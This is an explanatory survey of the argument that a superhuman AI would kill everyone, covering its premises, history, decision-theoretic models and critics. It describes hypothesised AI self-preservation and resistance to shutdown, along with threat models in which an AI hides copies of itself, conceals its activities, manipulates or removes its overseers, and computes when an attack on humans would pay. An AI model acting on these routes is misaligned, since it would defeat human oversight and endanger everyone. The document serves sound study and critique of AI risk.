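# The standard argument that a superhuman AI would kill everyone: its premises, its support and its critics

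## What does the argument say?

The standard argument for extinction by artificial intelligence (AI) is that an AI only moderately more capable than the best humans would, by default, kill every human being. Its best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the argument, the AI would not need to hate people to kill them. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would kill people because their deaths would let it make more paperclips.

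Two claims carry most of the weight. The ease premise is the claim that a moderately superhuman AI could kill all humans without great difficulty if it tried. The incentive premise is the claim that most of the goals such an AI might have would give it a reason to remove humans. Set out in steps, the whole argument runs:

1. Someone builds a moderately superhuman AI that pursues goals.
2. The things it wants for their own sake do not include human survival.
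3. Most goals of that sort favour removing humans (the incentive premise).
4. The AI is able to kill all humans without great difficulty (the ease premise).
5. So, by default, it does.

"By default" means "unless someone succeeds in preventing it," so a proponent can grant that a safe superhuman AI is possible.

### Goals and intelligence

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a terminal goal. If someone buys a train ticket to see an old friend, seeing the friend is the terminal goal and getting the ticket is an instrumental one. Saying that an AI "wants" something doesn't imply that it has feelings or consciousness. A chess program "wants" checkmate in the sense that it picks moves that lead to it.

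Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of tax returns. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but most people do because failing to file brings trouble that would disrupt their other plans. Bostrom's candidates for these shared instrumental goals are survival, keeping one's present goals unaltered, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

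Step 2 draws on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any terminal goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible mind at nearly every point on the graph. A brilliant mind could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He uses this definition to answer a common objection, that a truly intelligent being would see that killing everyone is wrong. He can accept that there are moral facts, and even that a fully rational agent would act on them. A machine might still plan superbly but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts, and its planning ability is what would make it dangerous. He borrows an example from the philosopher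 Derek Parfit, an imaginary man who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

The orthogonality thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version in three steps, arguing first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, then that humans who could build a human-level AI could give it any of an extremely broad range of goals, and finally that the same holds for any superintelligence humans could build, directly or indirectly. This version is closer to engineering, but it still concerns what people could build, not how likely they are to build it. Bostrom acknowledges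 in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence may be logically possible without being easy to produce. He also guesses that a machine devoted to the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one devoted to human welfare.

### Misalignment, takeover and extinction

An AI is misaligned when it has goals that differ from those its developers intended. Suppose a company wants a system that gives good medical advice, trains it by rewarding answers that patients rate highly, and ends up with a system that pursues high ratings. That system is misaligned, even though it has no desire to harm anyone. Misalignment alone does not establish step 2, because an AI could have unintended goals and still place some value on people staying alive.

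Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people die. For example, AIs could run the armies, factories and banks while several billion humans live on, well fed but unable to change any of it. Extinction means the death of every human. A plague that killed 99% of humanity would not be extinction, because some 80 million people would survive. An AI can also have a reason to gain power without ever taking over, just as many people have a reason to get rich but never do.

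Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between these outcomes. *The Basic Case For Doom*, a short essay for general readers, concludes that a misaligned AI will kill everyone or do "something similarly bad". The distinction matters for the ease premise, because seizing control of the world's governments is quite a different task from finding the last family on a remote island. It may not matter to someone deciding whether to worry.

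### Why the machine need not be godlike

A moderately superhuman AI is better than the best humans at most strategic, scientific and technical work, but experiments, materials and time still limit it. It might design a better experiment than any living biologist could, but it would still have to wait for the cells to grow. It could not quickly work out all of biology from a textbook.

The AI in this argument can have limits, because its opponent, humanity, has them too. No chess program plays perfectly, yet *The Basic Case For Doom* points out that even the best human players are no longer close to the best programs. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces and know all the rules, whereas an AI would start without factories or soldiers, in a world it only partly understood. The comparison shows that an AI would not have to be perfect, but not how much better than humans it would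 have to be.

Earlier versions of the argument relied on a larger jump in AI capability. In 2016 Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan four statements and asked which of them he denied. The third was that AIs might gain capability very rapidly, exceed humans by a large margin, or both. Caplan accepted instrumental convergence but rejected the third statement. His doubts about speed do not refute the moderate version of the argument, because an AI could also build up its lead slowly.

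But lowering the bar makes the incentive premise harder to defend. Bostrom's strongest claims about AIs gathering resources without limit concern what he calls a singleton, a superintelligence with no serious rivals or opposition. He grants that agents without efficient technology for expansion may often find it not worth the resources it would take, and that the same may be true of agents competing with others of similar power. A moderately superhuman AI could well be in either position, at least at first.

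### What the two core premises leave out

The argument needs both core premises, that a superhuman AI could kill everyone and that it would have a motive to. Yudkowsky himself coined the term "giant cheesecake fallacy" for the mistake of inferring what an AI will do from what it could do. The LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* quotes his parody, which reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The wiki's first serious example is the inference from "AI could wipe out humanity" to "we should not build AI", which leaves the assumption of a motive unstated. Inferring capability from motive is also a mistake, since many people have a reason to empty a bank vault but no means of doing it.

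Even together, the two premises lead to the conclusion only if someone builds the AI, it pursues goals, and those goals leave out human survival. These conditions are steps 1 and 2, and each is open to dispute.

Another gap lies inside the numbered argument, between "most goals" in step 3 and the goals of the particular AI that someone builds. Most whole numbers are too long to write down, but the numbers that people write on cheques are short, because nobody picks them at random. The argument therefore needs an added premise that the AI's actual goals resemble the majority in the relevant way. Caplan made a related complaint about Yudkowsky's version. That AIs are "not automatically nice" struck him as a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is, and he said that the conclusion required something stronger: a non-trivial chance that AIs will be dangerously un-nice. (He found this plausible,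 though only because he expected governments to build such AIs on purpose.)

An AI with a reason to kill everyone may also have a stronger reason not to. Bostrom allows that people might arrange circumstances so that an AI best serves its own goals by promoting human welfare, but he warns that this would last only as long as the circumstances did. An AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi, for example, would change its behaviour at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying the human species than from cooperating with it. So the argument must include the premises that no stronger reason or built-in restraint holds the AI back and that neither people nor other AIs stop it in time.

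*The Basic Case For Doom* makes some of this explicit in four steps: we will build superintelligent AI, it will be agent-like, we will fail to align it, and an unaligned agent will kill everyone or do something about as bad. The first three steps are premises left out of the bare claim that such an AI could easily kill everyone and would have an incentive to do so. The fourth step combines ease and incentive, so when a sceptic rejects it, it is hard to tell which of the two they are rejecting.

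### Bensinger's five premises

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical statement of the argument with explicit premises and a conclusion. MIRI's Rob Bensinger responded with a more careful reconstruction, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023). He called the structure artificial because, he wrote, people who expect disaster reach that conclusion by adding up many lines of evidence, not by a crisp deduction.

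His argument concerns "STEM-level AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. In paraphrase, the premises are:

1. **Substantial difficulty of averting instrumental pressures.** STEM-level AGIs that understand their situation and do not value human survival as an end will want to kill all humans if they can.
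2. **Substantial difficulty of value loading.** STEM-level AGIs will not value human survival as an end.
3. **High early capabilities.** Developers will scale early STEM-level AGIs to the point where they understand their situation and can kill all humans if they want to.
4. **Conditional ruin.** Suppose it is very likely that no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination will come before the invention of STEM-level AGI. Then, given the first three premises, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.
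5. **Inadequacy.** It is very likely that no such breakthrough will come in time.

Bensinger qualifies each of the first three with "as a strong default, absent alignment breakthroughs", and the third also assumes no breakthrough in global coordination. "Early" usually means within five years of when a developer correctly recognises that it could build such a system within a year.

The first premise is the incentive premise in a stronger form. Bensinger points out that ordinary instrumental convergence is too weak for the purpose, since an AI might seek money and computers and leave people alone. He needs what he calls catastrophic instrumental convergence, the claim that a wide variety of terminal goals favour strategies that kill all humans, given the opportunity. He attributes a conditional strategy to most goals that do not specifically value human welfare: on finding "a sufficiently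 cheap and reliable way to kill all humans", take it. (Humans, in his view, are potential threats, and they use resources that could serve other ends.)

An AI could follow that strategy and still cooperate with people for years, as long as it had no reliable way to kill everyone at little loss to itself. This condition also links the two core premises. If killing everyone turns out to be risky or to require a lot of resources, the ease premise weakens, and so does the incentive, because the AI has less reason to try. The AI's losses also have to include whatever it would lose along with the humans, such as the people who keep its power stations running.

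Bensinger's third premise serves as the ease premise, and it is partly a forecast about companies. He says that developers will soon scale up machines that match human scientists until those machines can kill everyone. He does not say that they could do so while merely on a par with human scientists. If no single AI were strong enough, he would expect several to coordinate.

He also uses the word "goal" broadly. The system may have several goals, they may change over time, and it doesn't need a model of itself, as long as it steers toward outcomes. This makes it easier to believe that future AIs will have goals, but it may make it harder to believe that those goals lead to catastrophe. Bostrom argues that a system has a reason to survive if its goal extends some way into the future. A system whose goals changed every week would have less reason to survive.

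The word "averting" in the first premise refers to the further claim that even the most careful developers will fail to remove these pressures from an AI powerful enough to be useful. Bensinger means useful for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would keep everyone else from destroying the world with their own AGI.

### Where the argument came from

Parts of the argument are older than any full statement of it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested that a program told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. The paperclip maximiser dates from 2003, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote about it.

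In *The Basic AI Drives* (published in a conference volume in February 2008), Omohundro (2007) turned such stories into a general thesis. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He concluded that harmless goals do not guarantee a harmless system, which is a much weaker claim than that AI would kill everyone.

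Yudkowsky (2008) wrote a chapter on AI for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and the cheesecake parody comes from a draft of it. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom stated the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses in the wording that later writers mostly quote. He also connected an AI's pursuit of resources to killing people, observing that humans might be threats to an AI and are certainly made of physical resources. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both theses to a wide readership, along with the claim that machines far beyond human ability would probably soon follow machines that matched it.

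Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect ruin, *AGI Ruin*, shifted the emphasis to practical difficulties. As Bensinger reports it, Yudkowsky concedes that a safe AGI is possible in principle, but humanity would have to build one under time pressure and with something like its present understanding. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to a hostile review in Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, they argue that developers cannot fully specify an AI's goals because they now train systems instead of programming them line by line, and that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would pursue them relentlessly and eliminate the people who interfered.

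## Why would killing humans help with almost any goal?

Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. It neither likes nor dislikes people, but according to the incentive premise, it would still have a reason to remove them. The first step of the argument is that the machine would adopt a few instrumental goals to help it calculate the digits, none of which involve people. The second step, which has more gaps, is that pursuing those goals would lead to human deaths.

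### From digits to power stations

The machine will produce more digits of pi if it keeps running, so it has a reason to survive. It will also produce more if its goal stays the same, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. A faster algorithm, better chips and more electricity would each increase its output, so it has a reason to seek those too. These are Bostrom's five shared goals, and the same reasoning works if the machine's goal is to make paperclips or cure cancer.

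Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, derives much the same list for an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent scores each outcome by how well it meets the agent's goals, weights the scores by probability, and picks the action with the highest total. An AI that could rewrite itself would have a reason to become more like this by removing inconsistencies in its preferences. Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that such inconsistencies waste an agent's resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. Bostrom is more cautious, noting that fixing an inconsistency takes effort and that an agent that expects nobody to exploit it may lose little by leaving it alone.

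He qualifies the other shared goals in similar ways. Software can copy itself, so an AI may care less about preserving any one copy than about preserving its goal. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to be clever itself. So most agents have some reason to pursue the five goals in most situations, but how much they want them varies.

The incentive to gather resources depends especially on whether the terminal goal can be completed. An AI calculating digits of pi can always use another power station. Bostrom argues that even an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips might gather resources without limit, because it could keep checking that there really were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the AI would carry on as long as it had nothing better to do and lost nothing important by checking. That condition would be easy to meet if the AI were alone in the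 universe, but much harder if it had to fight eight billion people to keep checking.

### People as a threat

The first reason the shared goals could lead an AI to kill humans is that humans can switch it off or alter it. Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, even by murder, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. The robot would also resist being altered to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

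The example moves quickly from a harmless goal to a killing, but only one person dies. For the argument to extend to everyone, the AI has to see all humans as it sees the roboticist, as people who could find its computers and shut them down, or learn how to. Even then, stopping people permanently might not require killing them. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* counts both killing and containing people as ways to defeat them. Karnofsky finds his arguments on this step reasonably convincing, but less so than the rest of his essay.

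An AI could also try to get out of humans' reach. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list what they would do in the AI's place. They would hide copies of themselves where nobody would look, perhaps in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. They would build up supply chains by hiring people to each do a small task without knowing about the others. Last, they would remove humanity's ability to interfere, such as its ability to detonate nuclear weapons near the AI's factories. Until then, the AI would have a reason to hide what it was doing. Most of this plan is about escape, and an AI that had escaped completely would be at less risk of being shut down.

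Humans would still pose a second threat to the AI, because people who have built one AI can build another. A rival superintelligence might take half of the available resources or destroy the first one. Yudkowsky and Soares call preventing this an urgent goal with a deadline that the AI does not control, and they think the deadline might even push a young AI into acting too early. Starting with several AIs would not remove the problem, because a group that had agreed to divide the world's resources would have the same reason to keep out newcomers.

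On both routes the AI's plan is directed at people, because what they might do is the problem it is trying to solve. Killing on these routes would be intentional, though not hateful. But both routes are about what people are able to do, which leaves room for less drastic measures. A family of subsistence farmers is not about to shut down a data centre or build one. The AI would need some further reason to kill them, such as the worry that their grandchildren might. (Whether an AI in control would do as well by disarming people is a question in its own right.)

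### People as material, and people in the way

The third route concerns resources. Humans use land, fuel and electricity that an AI could use, and Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that you are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else". The atoms are the weakest part of this route, because all living humans together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a quarter of the world's annual steel production. The land people use is worth far more. Farming takes up nearly half of the planet's habitable land, and an AI that covered it with solar panels would starve most of humanity even if it never attacked anyone.

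An AI could also buy what it wants. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways of getting other people's resources. Some critics have argued that trade would keep a powerful AI peaceful, because even a party that is worse at everything can have something worth buying. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) reply with a mathematical model in which agents trade and cooperate only as long as this brings them more than taking the resources by force or other means. On this view, an AI would buy electricity from a town only while seizing the power station was risky.

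Their model also defines indifference exactly. It divides the universe into regions, and an agent is indifferent to a region if the region's final state doesn't affect the agent's utility. Such an agent will still use the region whenever something in it would help elsewhere, whereas a person who is indifferent to a place, in the ordinary sense, leaves it alone. Yudkowsky and Soares mean much the same when they say that the danger comes from indifference. Their imagined AI cares about a great many strange things, perhaps millions, none of which is best achieved with humans alive, happy and free.

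In the fourth route, industry makes the planet unlivable as a side effect. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an AI told to cure cancer that builds robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. Waste heat could do such damage on a large scale. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine factories that copy themselves across the floor of shallow seas and run on geothermal energy or nuclear fusion. Nearly all the energy they used would end up as heat. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, after ten years the waste heat would equal about a sixth of the absorbed sunlight, enough to warm the surface by more than 10°C. Two more doublings would bring the warming to nearly 40°C and end farming almost everywhere.

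The fourth route doesn't require an AI to decide to kill anyone. It would also affect people who pose no threat to the AI, because even remote islands would warm. The third route mostly doesn't require a decision to kill either, since an AI can take farmland without aiming to harm the farmers, though taking people apart for their atoms would be deliberate.

But people would not sit and watch the sea heat up. They would try to shut the factories down, and the AI would then be back on the first route with a reason to stop them. So a plan that begins in indifference leads to intent unless the AI has already made resistance hopeless. A moderately superhuman AI would also need years to build industry on this scale, and it might limit the growth to keep its own machines cool. (Machines can stand a good deal more heat than wheat can.)

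### When an attempt pays

All of this gives an AI something to gain from removing humans, but whether it should try also depends on what it would lose by failing. Suppose an AI's goal has a 0.90 chance of success if it leaves humans alone and a 0.99 chance if it succeeds in removing them. Suppose also that if it tries and fails, humans destroy it and its goal has no chance.

Let *q* be the probability that the attempt works. The AI then has a 0.99 × *q* chance of achieving its goal if it tries, and a 0.90 chance if it leaves people alone. Trying is better only if *q* is greater than 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91.

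Now take two AIs with exactly this goal. The first is weak and would have a 1% chance of removing humanity. Trying would cut its prospects from 0.90 to about 0.01, so it cooperates. The second is strong enough to succeed 98% of the time. Trying would raise its prospects to about 0.97, so it attacks. Neither is kinder than the other, and the whole difference lies in how easy the task is for each. This is why the incentive premise depends on the ease premise. Cold Takes makes a similar point about humans. Plenty of people want to be rich, and controlling the world would help, but hardly anyone tries it because it isn't an available option. (Some would also think it wrong, and Karnofsky doubts that developers could reliably train that restraint into an AI.)

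The threshold depends on the other probabilities. The AI's chance of success is *a* if it leaves people alone, *b* if it kills them all and *f* if it tries and fails. If *b* is greater than *a*, trying improves its chance of success when *q*, the chance that the attempt works, is greater than (*a* − *f*)/(*b* − *f*).

| Situation | Leaves humans alone | Removes them | Tries and fails | Trying pays if *q* is above |
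|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Failure is only a setback | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Humans will probably shut it down anyway | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.10 |
| It needs people to run its power supply | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0 | never |

The third case should worry anyone who plans to control AIs by threatening to turn them off, because an AI that expects to lose everything anyway has a reason to gamble even when it is unlikely to win. The prospect of a rival AI has the same effect, because it lowers what the first AI can expect from staying peaceful.

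Open-ended goals can lower the threshold much further. The pi machine would judge its options by the expected number of digits, which has no upper limit. If it expected a thousand times as many digits from a world without people, and nothing from a failed attempt, a chance of success just over one in a thousand would make trying better than leaving people alone forever. Waiting would usually be better still. If a few years of good behaviour would raise its chance from 1% to 50%, attacking now would give up most of that chance. So a weak AI with an unlimited goal would normally cooperate too, at least until it was stronger or ran out of time. Omohundro thinks a losing AI might even accept changes to its goals to avoid destruction or imprisonment.

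### Human oversight as a cost

Aaron Kingsley Clark, of Eastern University in Pennsylvania, works out the first route in more detail in *The Veto Variable* (2026). He treats the human power to override an AI as an expected loss to almost any lasting goal. This power, which he calls the veto, lets people change, limit, suspend or end the AI's goal, or the AI itself, at any time and for any reason. If *v* is the probability that people use the veto and *L* is the expected loss to the goal when they do, the expected loss from the veto is *v* × *L*. In the example above, if the figure is 0.90 rather than 0.99 only because there is a one-in-eleven chance that people will shut the AI down for good, the expected loss from the veto is 0.09.

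The claim holds only if the goal takes time and does not require that people exist and do well. The AI must also be what Clark calls settled, meaning that it does not value correction as information about what it should want or as a way to catch its own mistakes. An AI that expected its overseers to catch its errors could gain more from their interference than it lost. Clark admits that under these conditions the claim is close to true by definition.

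Clark then compares four ways the AI can respond to the veto: comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the power, or remove them. Removing them ends the veto, but the AI also loses whatever humanity supplies, such as electricity, spare parts and repairs. If losing those supplies would hurt the AI's goals more than the veto does, removal is worse than compliance, even if removal took no resources and was certain to work (the last row of the table). Clark expects this protection to weaken as AIs become more capable and need people less. His comparison covers only a single decision, so it cannot represent an AI that spends years making itself safe from retaliation and then strikes.

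Clark observes that employees and companies face a similar choice and essentially never remove those who have power over them. Instead, they lobby, withhold information and become too big to fail. So the first route may lead more naturally to quiet takeover than to extinction. He argues that this holds even for an AI that correctly aims at human welfare. Such an AI could not gain by wiping out humanity, since that would destroy what it cares about, but it might still manipulate its overseers. Clark estimates that these overseers, counting every leading AI company and its regulators, number about 20,000 out of 8.1 billion people. If manipulation harms only them, and the AI simply adds up everyone's welfare, the harm barely changes the total. The harm is no longer negligible on theories of welfare that count everyone's loss of self-government as a harm.

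Would an AI work any of this out for itself? Clark gave eight AI models from different companies a bare statement of the premises and asked what followed. He had asked each of them once in a pilot, and three had stopped short of concluding that the AI had a reason to make an override less likely, because his wording put the override outside its control. He fixed the wording and collected 79 answers. Six of the eight models went through the whole derivation in most of their answers, and no answer cited an author or a result. Another AI model did all the scoring, and a list of premises that neat does lead the reader along. The experiment suggests that a capable AI would not have trouble finding the argument, but Clark himself says that it establishes nothing about what any AI wants. (The work is a preprint, which he revised through forty-five rounds of criticism by panels of AI models, and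 he does not present that as peer review.)

He makes a larger concession, that the argument doesn't establish how strong the incentive is: "[D]irection without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction." Hardware failures also hinder every lasting goal, and the veto might hinder them only slightly. Its effect should be tiny for an AI that behaves well, because people would have little reason to override it. If the chance of a shutdown in the example were one in a thousand instead of one in eleven, removing humanity would benefit only an AI that was more than 99.9% sure of success.

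## Has it been proved that most goals favour gaining power?

Several researchers have tried to work out mathematically how many goals give an agent a reason to gain power or avoid being overridden. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, and four co-authors. They proved that in a certain kind of simplified world, most goals make it best to keep one's options open, and therefore to avoid shutdown. The mathematics is not in dispute, but there is disagreement over what "most" means here and whether anything follows for real AI systems or for the people around them.

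### A robot with two choices

The theorem concerns a Markov decision process, which is a little like a board game for one player. The world is always in one of a limited number of states, and the agent always knows which one. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to the next state, sometimes partly by chance. Only the present state affects what can happen next, not earlier ones. Each state has a number called its reward, which the agent collects on every turn it spends there. The rewards represent the agent's goal, so an agent that wanted only to be in the kitchen would have a reward of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for everywhere else.

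Later rewards may count for less. The discount rate, *γ* (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by *γ* for each turn it is delayed. If *γ* is 0.5, a reward next turn is worth half as much as the same reward now, and a reward in two turns is worth a quarter as much. An agent with *γ* close to 1 is patient. A policy is a set of instructions for what to do in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more discounted reward.

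Suppose a robot has two choices. It can accept shutdown, which puts it in an "off" state that it can never leave. Or it can go through a door into a hallway, and from there into a red, green or blue room, where it will stay forever. So there are four final states.

Suppose someone picks the reward for each state by spinning the same wheel, which never gives exactly the same number twice. A patient robot will spend nearly all its time in a final state, so it heads for whichever of the four has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so going through the door is best in three cases out of four, and accepting shutdown is best in one.

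This depends on the robot's patience. If it cared only about the very next turn, it would compare the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the hallway, and each would be higher for half of the possible goals. Turner works through a similar case in his informal explainer, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. An agent can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. As the agent becomes more patient, the share of goals that favour waiting rises from a half to two-thirds.

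The more rooms there are behind the door, the less often accepting shutdown is best. With 99 rooms, it would be best in only one case out of a hundred. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" state while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's screens make it best to dodge the ghosts, even though most of these assignments look nothing like the game's real scoring.

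### Measuring power

People say that money is power because it helps with almost anything they might want to do. Turner and colleagues define power in the same spirit, as how well an agent could do on average across many different goals. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E(*V*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*))

*R*(*s*) is the reward for state *s*, and *V*(*s*, *γ*) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects from *s* onwards. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can no longer affect that reward. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per turn. Without it, the result would grow without limit as *γ* approached 1.

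If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the robot gets whatever reward that state has, which is 1/2 on average. The hallway has a power of 3/4, because the robot can pick the best of three rooms, and the best of three such rewards averages 3/4.

With *n* rooms the hallway's power is *n*/(*n* + 1), so each extra room adds less than the one before. A second room raises it from 0.50 to about 0.67, whereas a hundredth raises it by only about 0.0001. An agent can therefore prefer more power but gain very little from it. The gain could stay large if a few outcomes were enormously better than all the rest. Clark admits to the same gap between the direction of a preference and its size.

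Most goals can favour the less powerful position, so the theorem says more than the tautology that an agent does better if it is better able to get what it wants. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one road leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three final states, and another leads straight to two of the same three. The junction has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but two-thirds of goals favour the direct road, because for them the junction is a detour.

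Which stepping stones are useful also depends on what the agent can already do. Turner's explainer gives the example of someone who has to reach a random spot on Earth as fast as possible. That person should probably start by driving to the nearest airport, but not if they own a jet that can take off from anywhere. So a list of things that most humans would need may not apply to an AI with very different abilities.

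### What "most" means

The three-in-four figure assumes that rewards are set by spinning a wheel, but nobody chooses an AI's goals that way. If a designer always gave shutdown the highest reward, the robot would always accept it. Turner and colleagues avoid relying on any particular way of choosing rewards by counting relabellings instead.

A goal might give a reward of 10 for being off and rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for the rooms. Those four numbers can be arranged among the four final states in 24 ways. The 10 falls on the off state in six of them and on one of the rooms in the other 18, so the door is best in three-quarters of the arrangements. Any four different numbers give the same result. In the theorem, "most goals" means most of the arrangements in every family of this kind.

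The proof works by swapping rewards. If an arrangement makes the off state best, swapping its reward with the red room's makes the red room best, so the door becomes the best choice. Different starting arrangements always give different arrangements after the swap, so at least as many favour the door as favour shutdown. The general theorem applies the same method to whole sets of options, provided the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one.

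This proves only that at least half of the arrangements favour the door. But the off state could also swap rewards with the green or the blue room, which gives three arrangements favouring the door for every one favouring shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) generalised this idea in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In a small example where the earlier theorem had given a minimum of half the arrangements, they proved a minimum of three-quarters. They also suggest that perhaps only one in a million ways of assigning rewards to Pac-Man's screens would make it best for him to die at once.

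All of these counts give each arrangement equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely in practice, and they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorem therefore gives a proportion of possible goals. Estimating the probability that a particular AI will resist shutdown also requires an assumption about where its goals come from.

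### Turner's second thoughts

Optimal policies are also unlike anything that exists. An optimal agent always makes the best possible move, which requires it to know exactly how its world works. Turner and colleagues point out that their formula counts you as able to win the lottery, because there is a policy under which you buy the winning ticket. They sketch a version for more limited agents, based on the best policy that the agent knows about. Analysing a moderately superhuman AI would require something like this version, because an option that the AI hasn't discovered gives it no practical reason to do anything.

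Turner and Tadepalli replace the assumption of optimality with a weaker one, that the decision-maker is "retargetable". This means roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another, as swapping two rewards does. The result therefore covers many imperfect decision-makers, including some that learn from experience, but it is still a count over possible settings.

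Turner has become a sharp critic of how people use the original theorem. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of his explainer, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. In the theorem, the agent pursues the reward, but in real training developers use rewards to adjust a system, which may end up pursuing something else or nothing in particular. He has also conceded to an old critic that it was a mistake to think in terms of optimal policies at all. He still thinks that the theorems have interesting implications for agents that plan using goals of their own.

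He went further in 2024, arguing in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that there was no good evidence or argument that future language models would become an existential risk without anyone setting them a large-scale task. He still worried about people building AI agents and giving them huge projects, and about governments misusing AI. He did not retract the theorem, but his position means that its lead author would not use it as evidence for the standard argument.

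### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) uses the counting argument's own reasoning against it. He replaces the single off state with a network of states that he calls Dreamland. An AI that enters Dreamland can move from any of its states to any other, but it can never leave. It only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep, so for everyone outside it is effectively off.

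For Thorstad's argument to work, Dreamland only has to be large. Suppose it has nine states, and the robot's other choice is still the door to the three rooms. Nine of the twelve final states are then in Dreamland, so if someone spins the wheel for each state, the best one will be in Dreamland three times out of four. The same method that sent the robot through the door three times out of four now sends it to sleep just as often, although the rooms have not changed.

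Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then shutdown resistance would be easy to fix, because developers could tell their AIs about Dreamland and most of them would go there. Or defenders could reply that a sophisticated AI would see that all the dreams are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but he points out that defenders who make it have to give up the counting argument. If nine harmless states can count as one, the fact that shutdown is a single state no longer shows much about how often an AI would choose it.

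A more exact version of the reply assumes that the AI cares only about the world outside, such as how many paperclips there are. The nine dreams all leave that world the same, so they have the same reward, and one spin of the wheel sets it for all nine. The door is then best in three cases out of four again. But if the AI also doesn't care whether it ends up in the red, green or blue room, one spin covers all three rooms too, and the odds fall to one in two.

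So the proportion depends on which differences between outcomes matter to the AI, which is a fact about its goals, but the count was supposed to yield a conclusion without any such facts. This is the most damaging of Thorstad's objections because it applies to the theorem's central idea, not just to how people use it. It doesn't refute all of the informal argument, since an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can still make more of them while it is switched on.

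### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad also objects that the theorem is about AIs that avoid shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs AIs that are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He thinks avoiding shutdown matters mostly at a later stage, because it helps to explain why people couldn't simply switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower them. Turner and colleagues suggest a link between the two. They conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they present this as an extrapolation from their results and don't prove it.

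The word "power" can make the gap look smaller than it is. In the formula, it means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Thorstad notes that an agent could seek this kind of power to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. An AI whose goal is to save whales would normally have a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't save any while it is off, but this doesn't make it a danger to people.

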